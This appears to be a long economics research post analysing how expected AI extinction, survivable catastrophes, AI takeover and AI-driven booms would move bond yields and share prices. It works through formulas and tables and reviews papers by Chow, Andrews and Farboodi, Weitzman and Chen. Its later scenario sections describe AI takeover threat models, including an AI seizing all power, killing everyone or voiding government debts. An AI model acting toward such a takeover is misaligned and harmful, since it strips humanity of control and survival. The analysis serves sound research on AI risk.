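The paradox in the title is that people who recognise a high extinction risk have less reason to pay to reduce it. If well-being is constant and the family's size is stable, a hazard of 0.1% a year makes the expected future worth 1,000 years of present well-being. Cutting the hazard permanently by 0.01 percentage points adds 111 years. If the hazard starts at 1%, the future is worth 100 years, and the same cut adds just one. But the paradox depends on what prevention achieves, because removing the whole hazard for a single year is worth about one year of well-being whether the hazard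 was high or low.

Growiec and Prettner also report that the average person's discount rate is about 33% a year in experiments, but typically about 5% in macroeconomic models. These figures for ordinary impatience differ so much that nobody could detect an extinction hazard of a fraction of a percent by asking people how patient they are.

### How far the result depends on the model

Chow and colleagues apply this theory to AI. They define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction, and argue that expecting it would raise real interest rates in every main family of economic models. In the simplest models, which have one representative person, the hazard raises the rate as described above. It has the same effect in models where people cannot insure against losing their income, and in models with overlapping generations, where the young save for old age.

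The extinction effect is more robust than the growth effect. Rapid growth may not raise the rate if people care about status, new goods keep appearing or the gains are unequal. A chance of extinction raises the rate even then, because extinction affects everyone and makes payments worthless whether or not marginal utility diminishes.

Epstein-Zin-Weil preferences may be an exception. Chow and colleagues state that these preferences leave the extinction effect unchanged, which is correct if the hazard only reduces the weight people put on next year. But if extinction is instead modeled as an outcome with zero well-being and γ is above 1, people would give up anything to avoid the slightest chance of it, and the formula no longer gives a sensible rate.

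The main claim has stayed the same across several versions of the paper, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the 2026 version for it. According to Andrews and Farboodi, that version also allows for precautionary saving.

The original post's numerical model assumes that transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052, for a total of 63% over 30 years. If the AI is aligned, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and otherwise everyone dies. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the 30-year real rate is 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. It rises to 5.8% if the AI is sure to be aligned, and to 6.3% if it is sure to cause extinction.

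This difference between the best and worst outcomes is small because fast growth makes a long bond worth almost as little to its owner as extinction would. After 20 years of 30% growth, consumption is 190 times higher, so with γ = 1 a fixed payment is worth about 1/190 of what it would be without growth. In this model, the chance that AI arrives therefore matters far more than the chance that it is aligned. If AI has even odds of arriving within five years, and the same yearly hazard of about 13% after that, the 30-year rate rises by 13 percentage points.

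### Shares and bonds lose everything together

Unlike the disasters in Rietz's and Barro's models, extinction can't explain the equity premium. As Chow and colleagues point out, it sets the return on both shares and government bonds to −100%, so neither protects its owner better than the other. The extinction hazard lowers the price of a payment due on a given date by the same proportion whether a company or the government makes the payment. Shares and bonds therefore both have to offer about one extra percentage point of return for each percentage point of hazard, which leaves the equity premium unchanged.

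Share prices would still fall further than the prices of most bonds, because more of a company's payments lie in the distant future. If a company's dividends grow by 2% a year and its investors require a return of 7%, its shares are worth 20 times next year's dividend. An extinction hazard of 1% raises the required return to 8% and lowers the share price by 17%, to 16.7 times the dividend. A one-year bond would lose only 1%. If investors came to fear extinction, both share and bond prices should fall, whereas in a flight to safety bond prices rise as share prices fall.

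Andrews and Farboodi turn this into a test, which they use in their study of bond yields around the releases of AI models. The price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which the discount factor is above zero. If the ratio changes, something other than the chance of extinction must have changed.

### Doom and bliss

Finance theory usually assumes that the discount factor is never exactly zero. If it were zero in some future, a claim that paid only in that future would be free, and getting a possible payment for free is normally an arbitrage. But a claim that pays only if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because no one would be alive to collect, so a price of zero creates no arbitrage. Andrews and Farboodi therefore allow a zero discount factor.

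They point out that extinction isn't the only outcome that could reduce the marginal utility of consumption to zero. If AI made goods so abundant that people could consume whatever they wanted, an extra unit would add nothing to anyone's well-being. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, calls the two outcomes "doom" and "bliss". Its model has an uncertain date T after which nobody's well-being depends on the assets they hold. A bond's price depends on the chance that T comes before the bond matures, but not on whether people are dead after T or living in unlimited comfort. A rise in yields therefore can't show whether investors have become more afraid of extinction or more hopeful about an end to scarcity.

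For bonds, the equivalence is convincing, at least as an approximation. With γ = 2, a hundredfold increase in consumption reduces the discount factor to a ten-thousandth, which is close enough to zero. But the equivalence requires everyone who might buy the bond to share in the abundance. It also fails if people keep finding new things to want, because then only extinction brings the discount factor to zero.

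The equivalence is weaker for shares. If consumption and dividends both grow tenfold and γ = 2, a bond's payment loses 99% of its value to investors but a dividend loses only 90%. With γ = 1, the larger dividend exactly makes up for the lower marginal utility. Extinction destroys the value of both bonds and shares. So economists might be able to distinguish a fear of extinction from a hope of very fast growth by comparing share and bond prices, as long as the growth stops well short of bliss.

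### Would people and markets behave this way?

One of the many objections to Chow and colleagues' post was that the whole market might stop working. If everyone knew the world would end in five years, people would want loans they would never have to repay, but nobody would want to lend. With no trade, there might be no meaningful interest rate.

Lenders' reluctance, however, raises the rate. The model doesn't need any new loans, because trillions of dollars of government bonds already exist and somebody has to own them. If all the owners want to sell, the price falls, and the yield rises, until some of them change their minds. But if extinction within a year were 99% likely, the rate would have to be 9,900%, and it is hard to believe that anyone would lend on those terms or that shops would still accept money. The objection seems right about near-certain extinction, but not about risks of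 a few percent a year, which bond markets might plausibly reflect.

Another objection is that people should plan for the futures in which humanity survives and save as usual, just as a card player who can win only by drawing a particular card should play as if she will draw it, since nothing she does matters otherwise. The cases differ because only the final result counts in a card game, while people also enjoy what they consume along the way. If the world ends next year, a holiday this summer is still worth having, but money put aside for next year is not. The saving condition already gives no weight to what happens after extinction, but it does count what people consume before then.

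A better version of this objection is that people have little to gain by adjusting. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over 40 years, can save and borrow at no interest, has a γ of 1 and isn't impatient. With no risk of extinction, she would spend $50,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance that the world ends after ten years, she should spend about $54,000 a year in the first decade and $48,600 a year after that. Adjusting for the risk in this way is worth only about $50 a year to her. She might reasonably not bother, especially if borrowing costs her more than saving earns her.

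So the theory relies heavily on professional investors, but they can't easily profit from predicting extinction. An investor who foresees a crop failure can buy grain and sell it at a profit when the harvest fails. If she foresees extinction, she can bet on lower bond prices, but she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. If extinction comes with little warning, they won't, and she has no reason to push bond prices towards what she thinks they should be.

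Chow and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think it requires both a very sudden catastrophe and very slow markets. They add that people who expect extinction can gain without waiting for others to agree, by borrowing at today's rates and spending the money at once. This is true in principle, but lenders want collateral and regular repayments, so few people can borrow much this way. If the danger is gradual, with frightening incidents along the way, traders have time to be proved right and the theory works much as it does for other news. If it is sudden, bond yields may contain little information about it.

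Finally, less saving could reduce investment instead of raising rates. In the extreme case, where people can freely turn output into capital and capital's productivity never changes, an extinction hazard has no effect on the safe rate. Extinction destroys the value of capital and bonds alike, so a bond doesn't need to yield more than capital does. Instead, people consume more now and invest less, so the economy grows more slowly.

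More realistically, capital becomes more productive as it gets scarcer, so the rate does eventually rise by the full amount. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and wears out by 5% a year. To raise the safe rate from 4% to 5%, the economy would need about 15% less capital relative to its trend, which could take many years of low investment. Short-term rates would barely move at first. Long-term yields would rise sooner, because they reflect expected future rates, but by less than the one-for-one rule implies.

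## Theory: when the two effects cancel in bond prices

A catastrophe could kill many people, impoverish the survivors, and leave governments unable to pay all their debts. To see how this risk would affect bond yields, we need to combine the disaster and extinction terms in one formula. The arithmetic below uses the standard model but is not a published result.

### One formula for both

Let λ be the hazard of the catastrophe. If it happens, it kills a share f of all people, costs each survivor a share b of her consumption, and leaves bonds paying a share R of what they promised. To a bondholder today, a promised unit in that event differs from one in a normal year in three ways:

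1. She is alive to collect it with probability 1 − f.
2. If she is alive, she gets R units instead of one.
3. She is poorer, so each unit is worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much to her.

The multiplier on the promised payment is the product of these three numbers. The bond's price changes by a factor of 1 − λ + λ × multiplier, so for a small hazard the yield changes by

λ × [1 − (1 − f) × R × (1 − b)^(−γ)].

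If nobody dies and bonds pay in full, the change in the yield is the disaster term, which is negative. If everybody dies, f is 1 and the yield rises by λ, whatever the other values are. The yield also rises by λ if bonds pay nothing, so that R is zero. We therefore can't tell from a yield whether investors fear extinction or fear that everyone will survive but governments will repudiate all their debts.

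Catastrophe risk raises the bond yield when it threatens lives and lowers it when it threatens survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, separate these two kinds of catastrophe and give the 1918 influenza as an example of many deaths with little loss to survivors. A 1% annual chance of a pandemic that would kill 5% of people and leave everyone else's consumption unchanged would raise the yield by 0.05 percentage points. If instead nobody died but everyone lost 5% of their consumption, the same annual chance would lower the yield by 0.11 points with γ = 2.

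People would much rather lose 5% of their consumption than 5% of the population. Martin and Pindyck estimate that they should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption, now and in every future year, to eliminate major pandemics. The size of a catastrophe's effect on bond yields is a poor guide to how bad it would be.

The two effects nearly cancel for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and cuts the survivors' consumption by 30%. With γ = 2 and bonds that pay in full, the multiplier is 0.5 × 2.04 = 1.02, so a hazard of 1% a year lowers the yield by only 0.02 percentage points. That hazard amounts to a 26% chance of the catastrophe over 30 years, yet investors who accepted this estimate would pay almost the same price for a bond as investors who ignored the risk.

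The two effects cancel this closely only by coincidence. With γ = 4, the yield would fall by 1.1 points, and with γ = 2 but bonds that paid only 80%, it would rise by 0.2 points. The formula also assumes that a bond is worthless to an owner who dies, but people leave bequests. If the owner cared about her heirs' consumption as much as her own, and some heirs were sure to survive, f would drop out of the formula and the yield would fall by about one point.

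### How much extinction risk a partial disaster can hide

Investors may also be unsure which kind of catastrophe to expect. Suppose a share s of the possible catastrophes are partial disasters, in which nobody dies and bonds pay in full, and the rest are extinction. Let m be the multiplier (1 − b)^(−γ) for the partial disasters. The extinctions add λ(1 − s) to the yield and the partial disasters subtract λs(m − 1), so the total change is

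λ × (1 − s × m).

The two effects cancel when s = 1/m, however large λ is. If a partial disaster reduces consumption by 30% and γ = 2, m is 2.04 and the effects cancel when 49% of catastrophes are partial. If it halves consumption and γ = 4, m is 16 and the effects cancel when one in sixteen catastrophes is partial.

The table gives the share of catastrophes that must be partial for the yield to stay the same. If the true share is higher, the yield falls.

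| Survivors' loss of consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 30% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 70% | 9% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The choice of γ matters a great deal. Barro and Jin (2009), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, estimated the γ at which past disasters account for the equity premium. Their best estimate was close to 3, with a range of roughly 2 to 4, so if their model is right, the table covers the plausible values.

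In the one-in-sixteen case, a 1.5% yearly hazard of extinction and a 0.1% yearly hazard of losing half of consumption together leave the yield unchanged. At that extinction hazard, humanity has about a 26% chance of dying out within 20 years. So an unchanged yield shows that investors think extinction is unlikely only if we also know that they see almost no chance of a partial disaster.

We can't estimate the share s from history. The record of wars and depressions shows how large partial disasters have been, but extrapolating from it to extinction is doubtful. *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that most expected deaths from epidemics come from rare ones that kill much of the population, whereas economic downturns don't seem to have such a long tail. Anything that could kill everyone would probably have a different cause from the events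 on Barro's list.

Preferences that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time weaken the disaster term, so partial disasters must make up a larger share of catastrophes to offset extinction risk. With γ = 4, a loss of half and ψ = 2, the effects cancel when about one catastrophe in eight is partial, if the extinction hazard still raises the yield one for one. Investment instead weakens the effect of extinction risk. In the extreme case where people can freely turn output into capital, extinction risk doesn't change the safe rate but partial disasters still lower it, so any mixture that includes partial disasters lowers the rate.

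The two effects are so unequal because a payment can become many times more valuable but cannot lose more than all of its value. Extinction adds at most λ to the yield, while a partial disaster subtracts λ(m − 1), and m has no upper limit in the standard model. If yields rise by one percentage point purely because investors fear a catastrophe more, they must think its hazard has risen by at least one point a year, but if yields fall by one point for the same reason, the hazard might have risen very little.

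### The jump just before extinction

If survivors lose 90% of their consumption and γ = 4, the multiplier is 10,000, so a hazard of one in a million a year lowers the safe rate by one percentage point. If the same event killed everyone, it would raise the rate by a ten-thousandth of a point. At a loss of 99%, the multiplier is 100 million, and with the same one-in-a-million hazard people would pay 101 units today for one unit next year. As survivors' losses approach 100%, the effect on the rate becomes negative without limit, but if no one survives, the effect is slightly positive.

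Counting the deaths that would accompany such poverty does little to solve this problem. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) calls it "manifestly absurd" to consider consumption near zero without a change in population. But deaths would fully offset a multiplier of 10,000 only if the catastrophe killed 99.99% of people. If it killed 99%, a multiplier of 100 would remain.

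The assumption that bonds pay in full is the weaker one. If a government owes a year's output and output then falls by 90%, its debt equals ten years of the new output. It could not pay that quickly even if it wanted to, so there may be no bond that is sure to pay after such a disaster.

### Weitzman's infinite bond price

The economist Martin Weitzman studied this part of the distribution in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009). He asked how much consumption people would give up now for one guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now. That amount is the price of a very long-term safe bond.

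If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, the bond price is finite, as in the precautionary saving formula. But people have to estimate σ from a limited number of observations, so they should average over all the values it might have, including very large ones. With the vague starting beliefs about σ that Weitzman assumed, this average is a curve that looks much like a bell but has fatter tails, so extreme outcomes are more likely.

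In these tails, the probability of a collapse shrinks only as a power of its logarithmic size, while marginal utility grows exponentially with that size. Their product therefore grows without limit, so the expected discount factor is infinite. This holds for any finite amount of data and any γ above zero. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He thought it might also apply to a few other dangers, including "runaway computer systems", but he considered climate change the most worrying.

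To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He chose the minimum to match how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If γ = 2 and people value a life at 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. He thought the value for civilisation as a whole might be much higher, and a value of 1,000 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at 0.1%. Marginal utility at the minimum is 10,000 times today's level in the first case and a million times in the second.

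Weitzman then gave every outcome below the minimum this same very high marginal utility, even though the people in it are dead. That is reasonable for his purpose, which was to use the price of a sure future unit of consumption to measure how much the danger should worry society. But when applied to bonds, it makes extinction risk raise their price when it should lower it.

Suppose consumption would otherwise stay flat for 200 years, people aren't impatient, and there is a 1% chance that consumption falls below the 1% minimum. Weitzman's rule gives a bond price of about 101 and a yield of −2.3% a year. If the people below the minimum are all dead and their discount factor is zero, the price is 0.99 and the yield is +0.005% a year.

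### Putting a limit on the multiplier

Some economists doubt that the tails are fat enough for Weitzman's result. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries. He concluded that, with a tail exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which he thought implausibly high. But he seems to have confused two definitions of the exponent. Under the one he estimated, the threshold equals the exponent, so a γ of 3 would be enough.

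His data are also less reassuring for the largest collapses. The exponent is 4.2 for all falls of more than about 15%, but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, with a wide margin of error. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

Nordhaus's other objection is more persuasive. If γ is above 1 and well-being has no lower limit, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would reduce consumption to zero. Nobody behaves like this, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. For bond prices, however, the limit has to apply to marginal utility as well, because with γ = 0.5, well-being at zero consumption is finite but marginal utility is still infinite.

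Millner proposes a utility function whose marginal utility is proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η), with today's consumption set to 1. Here η plays roughly the role of γ, and the positive number ν keeps marginal utility finite when C is zero. Millner suggests that a ν above 1 might work well because the results are then not very sensitive to its exact value.

In bond pricing, limiting marginal utility with this function also lowers risk aversion. With η = 4 and ν = 1, marginal utility at zero consumption is only 2.4 times today's, so the jump in marginal utility almost disappears. But risk aversion at today's consumption is only 0.8, far too low for past disasters to explain the equity premium. With ν = 0.1, risk aversion today is 2.9, about what Barro and Jin estimate, and marginal utility can rise to at most 150 times today's level. A one-in-a-million hazard could then lower the safe rate by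 at most 0.015 percentage points, which is much more believable than a full point. Even so, a partial disaster could outweigh extinctions that were 100 times as likely.

Millner also describes an objection by Horowitz and Lange, and by Karp, that an infinite price for the first sure unit doesn't mean people would give up everything for the future. They would set aside some amount, and because they could then consume it in the worst outcome, marginal utility there would no longer be infinite. Millner replies that nobody can move consumption through a climate catastrophe with certainty. Both points imply that the infinite price doesn't apply to any bond that people can buy. Either the bond pays out goods in every surviving world, which keeps consumption above zero in all of them, or it isn't safe.

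### Different maturities

The analysis so far has used the same hazard every year and a permanent loss for survivors. Under these assumptions, if the two effects cancel in a one-year bond, they also cancel in a 30-year bond. If the dangers fall in different years, the effects need not cancel at every maturity.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a partial disaster that costs 30% of consumption, and a separate 5% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, these almost exactly offset each other in any bond that matures after both dangers have passed. In the table, one danger lies entirely within the first five years and the other between the tenth and the fifteenth:

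| Order of the dangers | 5-year yield | 10-year yield | 15-year yield or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial disaster first, extinction later | −1.0 points | −0.5 points | about 0 |
| Extinction first, partial disaster later | +1.0 points | +0.5 points | about 0 |

Comparing bonds of different maturities would reveal both dangers, even though 30-year bonds alone would show no sign of either. The yields on a 10-year and a 15-year bond together imply a rate for the five years in between. In the first row, that implied rate rises by one percentage point.

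Recovery has a similar effect even when both dangers fall in the same year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, all of it in the fifth year, and that 49% of catastrophes are partial, with a 30% loss for survivors, while the rest are extinction. The five-year yield doesn't change. If survivors have made up half of their loss by the tenth year, a payment then is worth less to them than one in the fifth year, and the 10-year yield rises by 0.33 points. If they have recovered fully by the twentieth year, the 20-year yield rises by 0.26 points, all of it because of extinction. Fear of extinction is therefore easier to detect in long bonds than in short ones, because humanity can recover from a depression but not from extinction.

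Bond yields may not reveal a growing danger if the risks of extinction and of survivable disasters both rise gradually over the same decades and the disasters cause lasting losses. The two effects could then cancel at every maturity, leaving yields unchanged.

### Shares against bonds

Comparing bonds with shares could distinguish extinction risk from the risk of partial disasters, even when both fall in the same years, because of the two, only the risk of partial disasters raises the equity premium.

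If shares lose the same fraction b as consumption, shareholders lose an average of p × b a year to a partial disaster with hazard p. But people value each unit lost in the disaster m times as much as usual, so they demand p × b × m in compensation. The equity premium rises by the difference, p × b × (m − 1). In the example with a 1.5% hazard of extinction and a 0.1% hazard of losing half of consumption (γ = 4), the safe yield doesn't change but the equity premium rises by 0.75 percentage points.

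The safe yield changes by the extinction hazard minus p(m − 1), and p(m − 1) is just the rise in the equity premium divided by b. So

extinction hazard = change in safe yield + (change in equity premium ÷ b).

Here that is 0 + 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5%, the correct value. Because γ has dropped out, one needs to know only how large a partial disaster investors have in mind.

In practice, the formula is hard to use. Nobody observes the equity premium directly, because it depends on the returns investors expect. Its changes may also be small. The premium rises by only 0.15 points if γ = 2, the total hazard is 1%, and partial disasters of 30% exactly offset extinction in the safe yield. Anything else that moves the safe yield also looks like a change in the extinction hazard. If investors expected half a percentage point more growth and γ was 2, the formula would show an extra 1% a year of extinction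 risk.

Claims on a single year's dividends would make a cleaner test than whole shares, because Andrews and Farboodi's result on the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date applies to them. With γ = 2, if investors see a 5% chance of a permanent 30% loss before the payment date, the price of the dividend claim falls by 2.9% relative to a safe bond, whether they think the chance of extinction is zero or 50%. But a fall in the ratio need not come from fear of partial disasters, because investors might expect lower dividends.

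AI complicates the comparison further. In Maresca's model of automation, which Marginal Revolution summarises, the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20% without a disaster in the usual sense, so a wider gap between the returns on shares and bonds doesn't prove that investors fear one. The gap could also narrow when investors do fear a disaster. Andrews and Farboodi mention work by Chen in which AI progress might raise share prices, partly because investors use shares as a hedge. Someone who expects AI to destroy her livelihood might buy shares in the companies that would profit. If those shares gain value in the disaster she fears, she will accept a lower return on them as the disaster becomes more likely.

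## Scenarios: what an AI catastrophe would do to bondholders and their bonds

In the combined formula, the effect of fear of an AI catastrophe on yields depends on how many bondholders would survive, how much poorer the survivors would be, and how much of the promised amount the bond would still pay. The table gives illustrative values for six outcomes. The last two columns show how many percentage points the yield would move if investors came to expect the outcome with a hazard of 1% a year.

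| Outcome | Bondholders who survive | Survivors' consumption | Share of the bond paid | Yield, γ = 2 | Yield, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | None | n/a | n/a | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Attack or accident with survivors | 90% | Down 30% | 80% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| AI takes control, bonds still pay | All | Down 30% | All | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| AI takes control, bonds are void | All | Any level | None | +1.0 | +1.0 |
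| Boom in which most households lose income | All | Down 25% | All | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Boom shared through taxes | All | 3.5 times as high | All | +0.9 | +1.0 |

Three of the six outcomes raise the yield, and in two of those three everybody lives.

### Sudden extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models AI risk as a one-time chance that everyone dies, which spending on safety can reduce. In the baseline case, the chance is 1% and comes ten years from now. Under these assumptions, even people who care nothing for future generations should want to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth almost two years of consumption.

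The same 1% adds only 0.10 percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond. A bond loses value only because its payment might be worthless, whereas Jones counts the whole value of the lost lives.

The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) separates disasters from extinction in much the same way as the bond formulas. It adds that a collapse with no prospect of recovery could be grouped with extinction, which makes sense for measuring the loss to humanity. For bond prices, such a collapse should be grouped with disasters as long as survivors can still collect on their bonds, because they will be permanently poor and will badly want the money.

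### An attack or accident that most people survive

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is a hazard of about 4% a year. But $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, so even with γ = 4, the risk of events of that size would lower the safe rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

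The institute also asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The first two figures imply a hazard of roughly 0.2% a year. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of all people and cut survivors' consumption by 30%, but bonds paid in full, the yield would fall by about 0.2 percentage points with γ = 2 and by almost 0.6 with γ = 4. If it killed everyone, the yield would rise by 0.2 points. With γ = 2 and a tenth of people killed, the yield would fall as long as survivors lost more than about 5% of their consumption.

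Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a disaster that need not kill anyone. A new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, each sector that uses it suffers damage worth between one and five times the sector's output, and half of those sectors can't switch back. They set the chance of a disaster at 20%, double the median from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, to include lesser misuses. If a disaster does happen, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the initial hazard is 1% a year. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly, over about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%, because a more capable technology also does more damage.

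Their model can't show any effect on yields because its household is indifferent to risk (γ = 0). The household values a unit of consumption equally whether it is rich or poor, so the safe rate is always 4%. With a higher γ, the risk of the same disaster would lower the rate. If the disaster strikes when the least dangerous 35% of sectors have switched to the new technology, and the old and new technologies are equally productive, the damage is about 30% of output. With γ = 2, a 1% annual hazard of such a disaster then lowers the safe rate by about one percentage point. This assumes that all the damage reduces consumption, which is doubtful for harm to democracy, for example.

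### A lasting loss of human control

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrange the possible futures as a tree. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In their version, four things decide the outcome:

1. AI that does every economically valuable task better than people arrives, with probability p₁.
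2. If it arrives, it takes over the important decisions, with probability p₂.
3. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, with probability p₃.
4. If its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when they later turn out to be flawed, with probability p₄.

Doom follows from the third or the fourth, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every probability is one half, p(doom) is 19%. It is almost the same, 20%, if such AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over. These two sets of assumptions imply different bond yields, because AI is certain to speed up growth under the second but has only an even chance of arriving under the first.

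Growiec and Prettner define doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they describe several ways it could happen, each with different effects on bondholders. An AI that doesn't care about people might take all the energy and kill everyone at once. Or it might look after people but neglect something they need, such as fresh water, and kill them years later when a new technology lets it cut off the supply. Until then, the economy might grow by 20% or more a year. With γ = 2, growth of 20% adds 40 percentage points to the safe rate, far more than the effect of an extinction hazard of a few percent. The AI might also simply stop working and leave people to rebuild with their own labour. The survivors would be desperately poor, as in a partial disaster, but probably no one would be able to repay their bonds.

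We can only guess how many people would survive an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and the expected share of people who die at about 50%. If bonds paid in full, the two effects on yields could then nearly cancel, as in the earlier example of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity.

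Bonds probably wouldn't pay in full after an AI takeover. Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover only if AIs gain effectively all power by some means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. An AI that took power this way might still choose to honour the US Treasury's debts, but investors could hardly rely on it. If a takeover voided the bonds, fear of one would raise yields by its full hazard rate, even if it killed nobody.

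### A boom that makes most households poorer

People can also become poorer while the economy as a whole gets richer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models an investor who fears this. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and wrote a preface and most of an appendix. AI agents generated the rest of the paper.

The economy has a representative household, which sets share prices on the stock market, and a group of AI owners, who hold private stakes in AI companies that the household can't buy. Each year there is a small probability p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. If it happens and people survive, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share halves, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). With γ = 4, the household then values an extra unit of consumption 3.2 times as much as before.

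Publicly traded AI shares offer partial protection. They initially pay 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises that to 32% of a larger total, so their dividends more than triple just when the household needs money. The household therefore pays a premium for them. The premium would be smaller if the household could buy the private stakes, which would protect it directly.

Chen adds a probability ξ that the singularity kills everyone. Since AI shares are useful only to survivors, a higher ξ makes them less attractive. These are some of the resulting ratios of share prices to yearly dividends:

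| Chance of a singularity per year (p) | Chance that it causes extinction (ξ) | AI shares | Other shares | Implied safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 11.5% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 11.9% |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 10.4% |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 11.1% |

At p = 1%, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, or 1.7 times as much if a fifth of singularities are fatal. (Chen also gives a simple formula for the ratio, but it is a poor approximation for AI shares here: at p = 1% and ξ = 0 it gives 76 instead of 26.5.)

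The last column adds a safe rate, which Chen doesn't compute, using the household's discount factor and assuming a bond that is sure to pay. Without any risk of a singularity, the rate would be 12.8%. That is much too high, as in Barro's simple model with the same γ, but the changes are informative. A 1% chance of a singularity lowers the rate by 2.4 percentage points, or by 1.7 if a fifth of singularities cause extinction. The rate would rise above 12.8% only if more than 68% of singularities caused extinction.

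The model shares another weakness with Barro's, because fear of a singularity also raises the price of ordinary shares, from 9.5 times dividends with no risk to 13.3 times at p = 1%.

The effect on bonds depends on which household sets their price. If that household starts with 70% of total consumption, as in Chen's later examples, a singularity more than triples the AI owners' consumption, so they would value a bond's payment little. If the owners set the price instead, this would raise the yield. Maresca's automation model also has a low safe rate because of who holds the bonds.

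Government policy could also reverse the sign of the effect on yields. Chen considers a larger singularity, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth, so that its consumption halves. With p = 0.5% and ξ = 5%, the implied safe rate drops from 12.8% to 5.3%. If the government instead taxes away 30% of the owners' consumption after the singularity and wastes more than a quarter of the proceeds, the household still ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption, and the safe rate rises to 13.3%. Investors who agree about the technology might therefore disagree about whether yields will rise or fall because they expect different taxes.

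In another extension, the household can pay to block AI development, and a sufficiently risk-averse household does so even when a good singularity is more than twice as likely as a bad one. Chen writes in the preface that this proposition is wrong as written because it holds only without extinction risk, and that the paper should treat consumption after extinction as undefined rather than zero. Zero consumption would make a safe bond infinitely valuable, but the price calculations avoid this by valuing every payment after extinction at zero.

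### Whether bonds would still pay

None of these models includes government default, but the combined formula shows its effect. As with Barro's disasters, fear of a catastrophe that everyone survives raises the yield only if bonds pay very little in the catastrophe. For a 30% loss of consumption, they would have to pay less than 49% of what they promised with γ = 2, or less than 24% with γ = 4. For Chen's 25% loss with γ = 4, the threshold is 32%.

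Partial default of the kind Barro assumed would not be enough for catastrophe risk to raise bond yields, but outright repudiation could be. If a catastrophe would cut survivors' consumption by 30% and bonds would then pay either in full or nothing, the risk raises yields when investors put the chance of nonpayment in a catastrophe above 51% with γ = 2, or above 76% with γ = 4.

An AI catastrophe could cause a default in several ways. After a destructive attack, a government might print money to pay for rebuilding, and the resulting inflation would reduce the real value of ordinary bonds. TIPS would protect their owners from this only while officials could still measure consumer prices. An attack on the computers that record bond ownership might only delay payment, but a delay during the worst year would remove much of the bond's value as insurance. New rulers, human or AI, might refuse to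 recognise the old debts.

In a boom like Chen's, output is higher than ever, so the government could afford to pay bondholders. But the US government raises most of its revenue from taxes on what people earn, so if wages collapsed it would have to tax the owners of AI instead. A government able to do that could also compensate households, which would make them richer and push yields up. A weak government might be unable to tax the owners or compensate households, leaving households poor and their bonds unpaid, which could also push yields up. So the case for lower yields is clearest when the government pays bondholders but does little for people who have lost their income.

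Other prices might help distinguish fear of default from fear of extinction. Investors who feared default would expect some governments to default and others to pay, and they might also buy gold, which no government has to repay. Extinction would make gold and every government's bonds worthless.

### Would a catastrophe leave enough survivors?

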